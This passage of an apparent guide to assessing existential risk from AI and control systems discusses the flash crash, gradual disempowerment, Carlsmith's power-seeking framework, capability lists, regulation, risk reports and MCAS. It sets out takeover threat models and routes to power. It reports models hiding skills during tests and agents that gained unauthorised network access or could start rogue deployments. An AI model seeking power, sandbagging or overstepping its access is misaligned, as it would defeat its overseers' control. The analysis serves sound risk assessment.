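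At 2:32 p.m. in New York, when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program targeted sales equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within moments, absorbed some of the contracts at first. But they don't hold large positions for long, and they were soon passing the same contracts among themselves. During the worst moments, they exchanged over 27,000 contracts in about 15 seconds while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings, according to official figures in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

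A simplified model shows how a rule based on volume could make this worse:

sales next minute = 0.09 × (other trading + m × sales this minute)

Here m is the number of times each contract the program sells changes hands, counting the first sale. Suppose other trading is 10,000 contracts a minute. The program's sales settle at about 990 a minute if m is 1, and about 3,200 if m is 8. Once m exceeds 11, sales keep growing every minute without limit. This growth occurs only when the selling rule is combined with the traders' habit of passing contracts on.

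By 2:45:28 p.m., offers to buy the E-mini had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. SEC (2010) slides from later that month show the S&P 500 down 4.35% for the day at 2:40 and 8.58% at its lowest a few minutes later. Some individual shares did far worse, with over 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

No program had to malfunction for this to happen. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders' pattern of trading didn't change when prices fell. Together with slower intermediaries, these traders never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund set out to sell. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* quotes the regulators' lesson that such interactions "can quickly erode liquidity and result in disorderly markets". The fund's part in the crash is still disputed. The data firm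 Nanex maintained that the fund's program never placed orders for immediate sale, but a later study found that half of the program's orders were for immediate sale.

### Why the market recovered

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds, though traders could still place or cancel orders. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its level before the drop. According to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), the Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points and finished the day down 348.

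The pause worked partly because no program was trying to get round it. A planning system that profited from falling prices might have sold just slowly enough to avoid triggering it. The programs also controlled only prices. The companies behind the shares had the same factories and customers at 2:46 as at 2:30, and some investors with money to spend knew roughly what those companies were worth. Afterwards, investigators could reconstruct the afternoon from trading records, and regulators could change the rules.

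By the standard of Step 1, the crash was a passive harm and an ordinary safety risk, despite its speed. It would have been more serious if every potential buyer had relied on the same programs to decide what a share was worth. For any group of systems that react to one another, an assessor should look for a way to halt them that doesn't depend on the systems themselves, and for people who don't rely on the systems and can tell when their combined output is wrong.

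### Ngo and Christiano on easily measured goals

Narrow systems might also push society in a bad direction too slowly to alarm anyone, whereas a market crash is hard to miss. In 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo examined this possibility in an essay on risks that don't depend on general, autonomous agents, and debated it with fellow researcher Paul Christiano.

Ngo was responding to Christiano's *What failure looks like* (paulfchristiano, 2019). Trial and error can train AI to pursue goals that people can measure, such as profit or the number of reported crimes. It works much less well for what people care about behind those measures, such as useful products or actual safety. A police force, for instance, might end up very good at suppressing complaints. Organisations that pursue the measurable goals would do better and control a growing share of resources. Human reasoning would gradually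 lose influence over society's direction, even while people benefited greatly from AI.

Ngo raised several doubts:

- Suppressing complaints on a large scale, against creative opposition, takes general reasoning and long-term planning. A system that could do it would be a capable agent with bad goals, which is the familiar worry about takeover.
- Most institutions are under little pressure to optimise anything so hard. Large technology companies have cash to spare, and governments heavily regulate sectors such as finance and health.
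- An automated economy would be easier to monitor in some ways than today's, and millions of systems with different simple goals might largely cancel one another out.
- People usually stop using a technology in ways that do unprecedented harm.

The second doubt looks weaker now. Ngo wrote that the United States didn't seem very concerned about falling behind China, though Christiano disputed this at the time. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, says that the American administration treats AI as critical to military dominance and that the Chinese state is putting vast resources into AI.

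Christiano mainly replied that he had never meant narrow or non-agentic systems. The AI in his story understands the world well, while people proceed by trial and error because they choose among systems whose workings they don't understand. He thought a social media feed steers the future towards political division only in the sense that a toaster steers it towards more toast. Division is a side effect, so improving the feed wouldn't make it better at dividing people. Ngo added a note saying he no longer fully supported that part of the essay.

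### Where they still disagree

The remaining disagreement was about what capable systems learn from training. Suppose developers train a system on ratings that people give its work after a week, then study its effects for a year before deciding whether to keep it. The system might have learned to do what people ask, or to do whatever people will rate highly.

Ngo expected the year-long study to tell these apart. It could be thousands of times more thorough than the training ratings, with whole academic fields working on it, and the system would have had no practice at fooling it. Early in training a system is also bad at fooling people, so it more naturally learns to follow instructions.

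Christiano expected the two kinds of feedback to be much closer. Developers will keep trying designs until one also does well in the longer study. If training already covers tasks lasting from a second to a month, a range of about a million to one, extending it to two years is a small step. A system that aims at high ratings could pass both tests, and nobody can test what people would want on full reflection. By the end, both thought the answer depended on how training generalises, and Christiano wasn't sure their probabilities differed much.

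Their exchange therefore does little to show that narrow, non-agentic systems threaten humanity's future. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* describes a version of the argument that does involve such systems, though its author doubts the conclusion. In that version, special-purpose AI pushes easily measured goals well past the point where they match what people want. But anyone making this argument still has to explain why people couldn't change course, as YouTube did when its recommender, which began by maximising clicks, was later changed to use viewers' own ratings.

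Carl Shulman, another researcher, pressed this point in the comments on the 2019 essay. He argued that if people still have fairly well-behaved AI, they will use it to build better AI and undo the damage. If they have lost the power to do that, they will soon lose nearly all control. paulfchristiano agreed that in his story AI systems would seize power by force not long after things went wrong, and said the essay had been misleading about this. He had focused on the earlier period because it was the last time people could have acted. Even on his account, the outcome becomes permanent because a group of AI systems can hold power against people.

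### Kasirzadeh's accumulating harms

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, such as a sudden takeover, with "accumulative" ones, which don't require a seizure of power. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions wear down society's ability to recover until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

In the paper's example, set in 2035, deepfakes and surveillance have destroyed trust, criminals have broken into household devices, and AI-designed financial products have made markets fragile. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, disinformation obstructs the repairs, and regional conflicts grow into wars. Flash crashes are one of the many small harms in the example.

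Most of these harms need no general AI and no planning by a machine, so the hypothesis is a serious challenge to the view that narrow systems can be dismissed. It depends on harm building up faster than people repair it. Suppose that resilience starts at 100, meaning that society can recover from any shock smaller than 100, and that AI removes 5 points a year. If people restore 3 points a year, resilience reaches zero after 50 years. If they instead restore a tenth of whatever is missing each year, resilience never falls below 50, though a shock of 60 could still be fatal.

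Jedlička criticises Kasirzadeh for describing a scenario in which feedback between parts of society only makes things worse, and people never assess what is happening and change direction.

Even without any correction, a collapse need not be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is so interconnected that a local failure can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. Interconnection explains how a collapse could become global but not why it would last, and most countries' economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years. Grey and Segerie cite an analysis that found an unrecoverable collapse possible but extremely unlikely. The possibility of recovery seems the most damaging objection to the hypothesis, which for now explains catastrophic risk better than existential risk. Kasirzadeh calls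 for computer simulations to test the hypothesis.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains permanence better. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't function without human work. Wages make up around 60% of the American economy's output, and consumer spending, which wages largely pay for, accounts for around 70%.

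If AI could do work more cheaply than people, competition would push companies to replace them and let AI make more decisions. Workers would lose much of their income and their ability to strike. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence the laws and opinions that might otherwise restrain them. All of this could happen without any AI system seeking power or betraying anyone.

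People might stay comfortable for a long time while their share of influence shrank towards zero. In the worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until people struggled to afford food, even as the economy boomed.

Cruel governments have existed before, but they needed soldiers, farmers and clerks, and they eventually fell if they failed to keep enough people alive. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could remove that limit. To establish that the result would be permanent, they would have to show that AI can replace people in nearly every role that gives them leverage, including in armies and police forces. They would also have to show that people won't use their remaining power in time, and that power wouldn't end up with a few human owners, as in Step 2.

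The first condition is hard for narrow systems to meet. Kulveit and colleagues point out that earlier machines automated particular tasks, such as weaving and arithmetic, and people moved to other work. A large enough collection of narrow systems could in principle cover every existing job, but each time people found a new kind of work, somebody would have to build another system for it. A general system could take over the new work almost at once. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require any single system to be general, but general systems make it far more plausible.

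The second condition faces the strongest objection. Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, imagine a society moving towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas history suggests that people would organise, fight over the technology and sometimes reverse course. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and stop the process, and argue that pressure in one area weakens resistance in the others. This shows that resistance would be difficult, but not that it would fail.

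A strike works only while employers need the strikers, so opposition that could succeed early might achieve nothing twenty years later. Jedlička doesn't claim that opposition would make the future safe, and expects that fear of advanced AI could cause severe conflict before the technology arrives.

An assessment of one product will rarely reveal any of this. In Chin's classification, no single agent is responsible for gradual loss of control, and much of the work of managing it must happen after AI is in use. The assessor can still ask what would happen if an organisation turned off all its AI systems for a month. If its staff could carry on, slowly and at greater cost, the organisation can still choose to stop relying on AI. If nobody there remembers how to do the work, it has lost that choice, even though every system passed its own safety test. The assessor should then find out how many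 other organisations are in the same position.

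## Step 8: Combine the findings into a judgement

Averaging a score for each answer would be misleading, because some findings matter only in combination, while others can replace one another. The launch controller in Step 2 would get a very low average, yet it could start a nuclear war. An agent with moderate scores for everything would appear far more dangerous, even if it ran on a sealed-off computer that nobody consulted.

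### What has to come together, and what can be replaced

If people have connected a system to a weapon that could end civilisation, or could use the system's designs to build one, Step 2 is enough to record a possible existential contribution. Poor results in the later steps don't cancel that finding.

Takeover is more demanding. For a system to take over by its own efforts, all of these probably have to be true:

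- It plans far enough ahead to gain power and make use of it.
- The model of the world behind its plans can represent what power would do for them.
- It is extremely good at something that brings power, such as hacking or persuasion.
- It has access to what it needs, or can get it.
- It chooses to seek power.
- People fail to stop it.

Long-horizon planning is the only one of the four candidate capabilities that is on this list in its own right. General competence appears in a weaker form, as the broad knowledge described in Step 6. Manipulation is one of several skills that give a system power, and episodic memory is one of several ways to continue a long plan. Gradual disempowerment (Step 7) needs a separate judgement because it could happen without any system planning it.

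Most of the means that Carlsmith says a power-seeking system might use have substitutes. A system could get money by stealing it, investing or selling services. It could get people to work for it through payment, promises, persuasion or threats, and it would need fewer people if more factories were automated. Secrecy is harder to replace (see Step 5), and hard to keep if the plan involves large-scale science or manufacturing, which needs conspicuous buildings and equipment.

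Suppose a system needs more computers and could get them by hacking, by paying or by persuading someone, with an independent 30% chance of success at each. Its chance of getting them is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If developers removed its ability to persuade, the chance would still be 51%. Removing its ability to plan would reduce the risk far more, because it would then have no plan that used the computers.

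Even a system that meets the first five conditions may not meet the last. Carlsmith cautions that outperforming the best individual experts doesn't mean outperforming the best organisations, which will have AI tools of their own.

### Whether seeking power would pay

A system could have every ability on the list and no good reason to use them against people. In a later essay, part of a series on solving the alignment problem, Carlsmith says that arguments about AI risk, including some of Carlsmith's own, have been too vague here. They point out that power is useful for almost any goal, but a system's overall incentives could still favour leaving power alone. The essay sorts the prerequisites for "going rogue", or seeking power in ways people didn't intend, into three groups:

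1. **Agency.** The system can plan, its plans drive what it does, it carries them through, and the options it considers include going rogue.
2. **Motivation.** It cares at least a little about causing some outcome in the world, and its planning horizon (Step 3) is long enough for it to gain the power and use it.
3. **Incentives.** Going rogue looks better to the system, all things considered, than its best alternative.

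Carlsmith illustrates the incentives with an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would have to lie, steal and then live under a false name. A simple formula captures her choice. She steals if:

p × (A − I) − (1 − p) × F > S

Here p is her chance of success, A is how much she wants what she would gain (her ambition), and I is how much she dislikes what she would have to do to get it (her inhibition). F is how much she wants to avoid a failed attempt, and S is how satisfied she is with staying honest.

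Carlsmith doesn't put numbers on these attitudes, but suppose A is 100, I is 20, F is 150 and S is 10. At even odds, stealing is worth 40 − 75 = −35 to her, which is less than S, so she keeps doing her job. She would switch once her chance of success passed about 70%, even if her morals and salary stayed the same.

The same could happen to an AI system as it became more capable. If it were almost certain to succeed in gaining power, its aversion to failure would hardly matter. If it also had many routes to power, it could probably find one that avoided its inhibitions, such as a route that involved no outright lies. A slight preference for extra power might then be enough to make it try. Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI risk assume a system this strong, and that the case is much less clear for weaker ones.

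People can make an AI system less likely to go rogue by shaping its goals and by limiting its options so that going rogue is difficult or unrewarding. Societies use both approaches to reduce theft, by teaching children that stealing is wrong and by locking up money.

Nobody can measure A, I, F and S inside a real model, and a system might not weigh its options as neatly as the framework assumes. The framework still helps show what an operator is relying on for good behaviour. If the operator expects good behaviour only because an attempt to misbehave would fail, the next upgrade could remove that reason.

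Carlsmith expects ordinary commercial development to supply most of the agency and motivation prerequisites, because companies want AI that can run a project or help a business grow over several years. He thinks existing agents meet many of them. The incentive prerequisites are therefore the most uncertain.

### Multiplying out the six premises

Carlsmith's 2021 report gives a rough idea of how much the risk depends on factors other than capability. It breaks the argument for an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The systems it considers have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

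| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Building ones that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
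| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Only the first premise is purely about what AI can do. Someone who was certain of it and kept the other five figures would get about 8%. The remaining uncertainty is about what companies choose to build, how well they train it, and how everyone responds when it goes wrong.

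Carlsmith's reasons for the two 40% figures show what might prevent a catastrophe. Developers may be able to train away much of the power-seeking they can observe, and fear of lawsuits or regulation may stop them from releasing systems they don't trust. A trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would still be far from disempowering everyone, and it could lead to recalls, new laws or bans, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer reactors. But this response might come too late if capabilities were improving very fast, and careful companies might lose business to careless ones.

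The 5% estimate is sensitive to its inputs, and Carlsmith's low and high guesses for the premises give results from about 1% to about 40%. Splitting an argument into many steps can also make the result too low, because people hesitate to call any step nearly certain. Six premises at 90% each bring the total down to 53%. Carlsmith recast the argument with three premises and got about the same result, but conceded that this was weak evidence from someone already used to the six-premise version. The calculation also leaves out catastrophes in which people misuse AI. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, without revising the probabilities of the individual premises.

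Capability accounts for more than one-sixth of the problem because it also affects the other steps, as Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* describes. A system that can do more reasoning out of sight is more likely to end up deceiving its developers undetected. People use more capable systems more widely, give them more access and check them less. Such systems are also better at escaping control and gaining power.

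The essay gives rough guesses for systems whose developers make no special effort against hidden misalignment. It treats AI that triples the speed of AI research as about as bad as a 0.25% chance of takeover. The figure rises to about 5% for AI that speeds research up tenfold, and to 25% for AI just capable enough to automate it fully. The exact values are unreliable, but the hundredfold increase illustrates why an assessor shouldn't apply one system's probability to its successor. Carlsmith's 5% likewise can't be used to rate a particular product, because it is an estimate about the world up to 2070.

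### What the standard lists include

*Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a 2023 paper by Toby Shevlane and co-authors from AI companies, universities and research groups, proposed testing for nine dangerous capabilities: hacking, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness and self-proliferation (a system's ability to copy itself and keep itself running elsewhere). According to the paper, extreme harm would probably require several of these in combination. The list still shapes how people test new models, although the ones it was written for are long obsolete.

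TakeOverBench, a website that tracks progress on these capabilities, uses eight of them and does not list deception separately. It also lists the capabilities required for each of four takeover scenarios. A takeover with weapons of mass destruction requires seven, including hacking and self-proliferation, and a takeover through persuasion requires six. A takeover by several AI systems colluding in powerful positions requires only long-horizon planning, situational awareness and political strategy. For a takeover through self-improvement, the site lists only AI development.

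No capability appears in all four scenarios, which supports the idea that many capabilities can replace one another. However, the self-improvement entry is too short to take literally. An AI system that was brilliant at AI research would still need a way to turn its improvements into power over people, so the entry seems to describe only how the scenario starts.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with EU law. Signatories have to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation. The Code also lists capabilities that could create such risks, including planning, manipulating people, acting autonomously, learning new tasks, evading human oversight, automating AI research and controlling physical systems.

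| List | Episodic memory | Manipulation | Long-horizon planning | General competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and co-authors | No | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| TakeOverBench | No | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| EU Code of Practice | Not by name; learning new tasks comes closest | Yes, and as a risk in itself | Yes | Assumed, because the Code covers only general-purpose models |

Memory may be missing from these lists because it is often part of the software around a model and does no harm by itself. This is consistent with the finding in Step 4 that a takeover probably doesn't require it. But an assessor who uses only these lists could miss that an operator had given an agent a permanent store of notes, which would make its earlier test results less reliable.

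The Code distinguishes capabilities from a model's tendencies, such as deceiving people or colluding with other models, and from its circumstances, such as the tools it can use and how much people oversee it. An assessor can make the same distinction for a system the Code doesn't cover.

### Where the law draws the line

The EU AI Act has one category for dangerous uses and another for powerful models. Even a very narrow AI system can be "high-risk" because of how it is used, for example as a safety component in a lift, a medical device, or the supply of water, gas or electricity. The "systemic risk" category applies to general-purpose models with the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

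A general model inside a water company's safety system could fall under both sets of rules. A simple thermostat falls under neither, because the Act doesn't count software as AI if it only follows rules that people wrote. Perimeter, the Soviet launch system in Step 2, would be excluded for the same reason, and also because the Act exempts military systems. The Act therefore doesn't cover the most dangerous simple controllers.

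The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission can enforce them from August 2026. The duties for most high-risk uses were originally due to apply from August 2026, and those for safety components in regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these two dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so an operator has to check the date for each product.

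California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk by its scale and its cause. The risk must be that a developer's most advanced type of model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
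- carry out a cyberattack, or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

If a faulty pump controller poisoned 60 people, the accident would be large enough to count as catastrophic under SB 53 but would have the wrong cause. Gradual disempowerment would not count either, because it involves no single incident. An AI-assisted attack that killed 60 people would count, even though it would not threaten humanity. Readers can therefore learn little about whether a risk is existential from a legal filing that calls it "catastrophic".

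SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but it lets them decide much of the content. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on its internal use of its models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. An assessor needs to read what a company promised before treating its compliance as evidence that a system is safe.

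### How a judgement goes wrong

Weak tests can make a dangerous system look harmless. Suppose an assessor puts the chance that a model has a dangerous skill at 20%, and a test reveals the skill 70% of the time when the model has it. A clean result lowers the chance to about 7%. But if the model recognises tests and usually hides the skill, so that the test reveals it only 10% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 18%.

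Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists this problem among its limitations. The company acknowledges that its models may be better at covert action, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes. Much of the rest of its case depends on these points, because finding no evidence of a hidden plan is reassuring only if the model couldn't have hidden one. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests may mean only that training taught the models how to score well.

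A sound judgement can also go out of date. An operator may replace the model inside a product without changing the product's name, or give the same model a web browser, a bank account or a memory. These changes often happen at the same time, because operators trust more capable models with more tools. An assessor who checks only the new model or only the new tool may miss what the two can do together.

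The list of connections is sometimes wrong from the start. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described the tests as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Developers had also switched off the models' usual cyber safeguards for the tests.

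Finding all the cases was difficult too. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 records of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The scan had missed a set of records that contained a fourth. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. An assessor should therefore test for access by trying to reach an outside computer from inside the system's environment, instead of trusting the description of the set-up.

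### An argument with a short life

METR made such a judgement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It assessed whether agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make it hard to shut down. It expected this limit to weaken substantially within months.

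*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) gives METR's view of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its July models as low. METR's best guess was that this rating was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

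Limited capability is a strong argument that a model is not an existential risk. If the model can't carry out a takeover, the assessor doesn't have to determine what its goals are, which is the hardest part of the problem, or whether monitoring would catch an attempt. But the argument no longer holds once the model becomes capable enough, and it depends on tests that can distinguish real inability from deliberate underperformance.

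METR's review was also fairly light. It was based on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing. METR had more access for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

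The risk ratings have been rising. In October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed a claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. By August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers, the company had raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". The commentary adds that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had become too easy to measure further progress. Two successive reports can therefore both rate the risk "low" even if the safety margin has shrunk between them.

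An assessor can estimate how long an argument of this kind will last:

time left = doubling time × log₂(dangerous level ÷ present level)

Suppose a system would need eight times its present ability to become dangerous, and its ability doubles every four months. It would take three doublings to reach that level, so the argument that the system is not capable enough to be dangerous holds for a year. If ability doubles every two months instead, the argument holds for six months. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as quickly as a year earlier.

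Nobody knows the dangerous level precisely, so the assessor should calculate the time left from the lowest plausible level and retest well before that time runs out. By November, Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, neither of which was among the July models METR had judged.

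## Four control systems assessed

A household thermostat, a flight-control function, a data-centre cooling system and a driverless car all measure something physical and adjust it. Their software ranges from a short rule to neural networks that plan a path through city traffic.

### A heating thermostat

An ordinary thermostat set to 20 degrees follows a rule like this:

- Below 19.5 degrees, switch the boiler on.
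- Above 20.5 degrees, switch it off.
- In between, leave it as it is.

The gap keeps the boiler from switching on and off every few seconds. Suppose it is 5 degrees outside. Every ten minutes the room loses 2% of the difference between indoors and outdoors, and the boiler, if it is running, adds 0.9 degrees. Starting from 19 degrees, the rule produces this:

| Minute | Room temperature | Boiler for the next ten minutes |
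|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.0 | On |
| 10 | 19.6 | On |
| 20 | 20.2 | On |
| 30 | 20.8 | Off |
| 40 | 20.5 | Off |
| 50 | 20.2 | Off |
| 60 | 19.9 | Off |
| 70 | 19.6 | Off |
| 80 | 19.3 | On |

The room is at 20.2 degrees at both minute 20 and minute 50, but the boiler is on the first time and off the second. So even this device has a memory, namely whether the boiler is already running.

If someone cuts the wire to the boiler at minute 80, the room cools towards 5 degrees while the thermostat's switch stays on. The thermostat does nothing else because its rule specifies no other action. Any harm is passive, and the thermostat rates "none" for planning, manipulation and breadth.

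The remaining factor is access. A thermostat that controls one boiler could at worst let a frail person die of cold or heat. A separate cut-out with its own temperature sensor protects against overheating, an alarm can warn of cold, and anyone can turn the heating off at the wall. Engineers can rate the cut-out using the failure figures in IEC 61508 (Step 1).

Connecting a thermostat to the internet adds more danger than giving it a cleverer algorithm. If someone broke into a manufacturer's servers and switched on a million 2-kilowatt electric heaters, demand would jump by 2 gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. That might black out a region. It is still an ordinary safety risk, because a person would have planned the attack and grid operators could disconnect districts and restart. Having each thermostat wait a random few minutes before acting on a remote command would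 remove most of the danger.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the model before it, in redesigned housings, and at steep angles these tended to push the nose up. Boeing's answer was MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, a piece of software that turned the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. In its original form it worked roughly like this:

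1. Read the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the air, from a single sensor.
2. If the angle is too high while the pilots are flying by hand with the flaps up, turn the tail nose-down by as much as 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds.
3. If the pilots press their trim switches, which turn the tail back, stop.
4. Five seconds after they let go, check the angle again and repeat.

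The two crashes, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, killed 346 people (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). In both, faulty data from one sensor made MCAS force the plane into repeated dives until the pilots could no longer pull out, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*.

Response time was part of the problem. Courthouse News reports that federal guidelines assumed pilots would respond within four seconds, while Boeing's tests had shown that they could take more than ten. The tail turns by about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and completes its whole movement in ten, so pilots who take that long start their recovery from a much worse position.

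Repetition made this worse. Suppose the pilots undo 2 of the 2.5 degrees each time. After four rounds, the tail is set 2 degrees further nose-down than when they started.

### Why MCAS was not an opponent

To the pilots, MCAS must have seemed like an opponent. They pulled the nose up, and a few seconds later the aircraft pushed it down again. In the Ethiopian crash, the crew cut the power to the tail's motor, which is the right way to stop MCAS, but at high speed the tail was too hard to move by hand. According to Fear of Landing's *NTSB Summary*, which walks through a report by American accident investigators, the power then came back on, the pilots made two nose-up inputs, and another automatic nose-down command followed five seconds later.

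By the test in Step 1, this wasn't strategic resistance, because MCAS couldn't work out a response to the pilots' corrections. Its software registered input from the trim switches but didn't represent the pilots or their intentions, or predict what they would do next. If a broken relay had produced the same pattern of input, MCAS would have issued the same commands.

The system kept acting because the pilots' correction moved the tail but didn't change the false reading, so the condition in the rule stayed true. Using the switches also reset the function, so each correction allowed another dive. The system needed no model of the pilots to work against them as effectively as a human enemy might have.

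The day before the Indonesian crash, a different crew met the same fault on the same aircraft, cut the motor's power and landed safely. MCAS didn't switch to another way of lowering the nose. An opponent might have done so, or waited to act until the aircraft was too low for cutting the power to work.

MCAS could move only one part of one aircraft, and its memory held little more than a timer and what it had just done. It didn't plan, communicate or conceal anything, but people concealed information about it. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* has sections on a plan to downplay MCAS and on Boeing's rejection of an indicator light for it.

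If regulators around the world had not grounded the aircraft in March 2019, and people had kept dying at the pace of those five months, about 830 a year would have died. Hundreds of aircraft had the same design, which is a shared cause of the kind Step 1 warns about, but each crash also needed its own faulty sensor. KSL's *US House report* says that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, required MCAS to take data from two sensors before the MAX could fly again.

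Conventional safety engineering works well for this kind of fault. If two sensors disagree, the software can switch MCAS off, which is acceptable as long as pilots can fly the aircraft safely without it. Engineers can also limit how far and how often MCAS moves the tail, and test the warnings on pilots who don't know what is coming. Barrett and colleagues' point about control systems also applies, since everything except the sensor did what its designers had specified, and testing each component separately would have missed the danger.

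### Google's cooling controller

Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which pumps, chillers and cooling towers remove from data centres. These machines affect one another in ways that simple formulas don't capture well. In 2016 DeepMind described training neural networks on years of sensor readings from Google's data centres. One group of networks predicted how efficiently the building would use energy. Two more groups predicted its temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system could reject any recommendation likely to break an operating limit. Human operators carried out the recommendations.

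In a live data centre, this cut the energy used for cooling by 40%. DeepMind also gave the result as a 15% cut in overhead, meaning all the energy that doesn't go to the computers. For example, if the computers use 100 units, cooling uses 4.5 and everything else uses 7.5, then cutting cooling by 40% saves 1.8 units. This is 15% of the 12 units of overhead, but only 1.6% of the building's total.

Two years later Google let the system act for itself. The operators had complained that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort, according to Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. Every five minutes, the new version did the following:

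1. It collected readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Its networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use.
3. It threw out settings in which it had low confidence or which broke the operators' limits, and picked the one that used least energy.
4. A separate control system at the data centre checked the choice against its own limits and applied it.

The savings grew from 12% to around 30% in nine months, while the training data grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. These figures don't show that direct control worked worse than the 2016 version, because Gamble and Gao measured energy per unit of cooling against past performance, and Google had deliberately confined the controller to a narrower range of settings. Within that range it still surprised its operators, for instance by making unusually cold water in winter, which saved energy.

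Google also tried a related approach on the server floor. *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (Lu, Ryu and colleagues, 2018) reports that a learning controller could safely regulate temperature and airflow there after only a few hours. All these descriptions are at least eight years old. An assessor today would have to ask what Google's data centres run now, and whether a more general model has replaced the networks.

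### What the cooling controller lacks

The 2018 controller plans under the definition in Step 3, unlike the thermostat and MCAS. It seems to plan about an hour ahead, or twelve of its five-minute decisions, if the published prediction window still applied.

Its model, however, represents pumps, temperatures and energy use, but not the computers it runs on, the people who could switch it off, or money. More computing power might improve its predictions, but it can't form a plan to get more. Of the three properties in Carlsmith's argument, it therefore has planning but lacks strategic awareness. It also lacks advanced capability, because its one superhuman skill is saving energy, which confers very little power.

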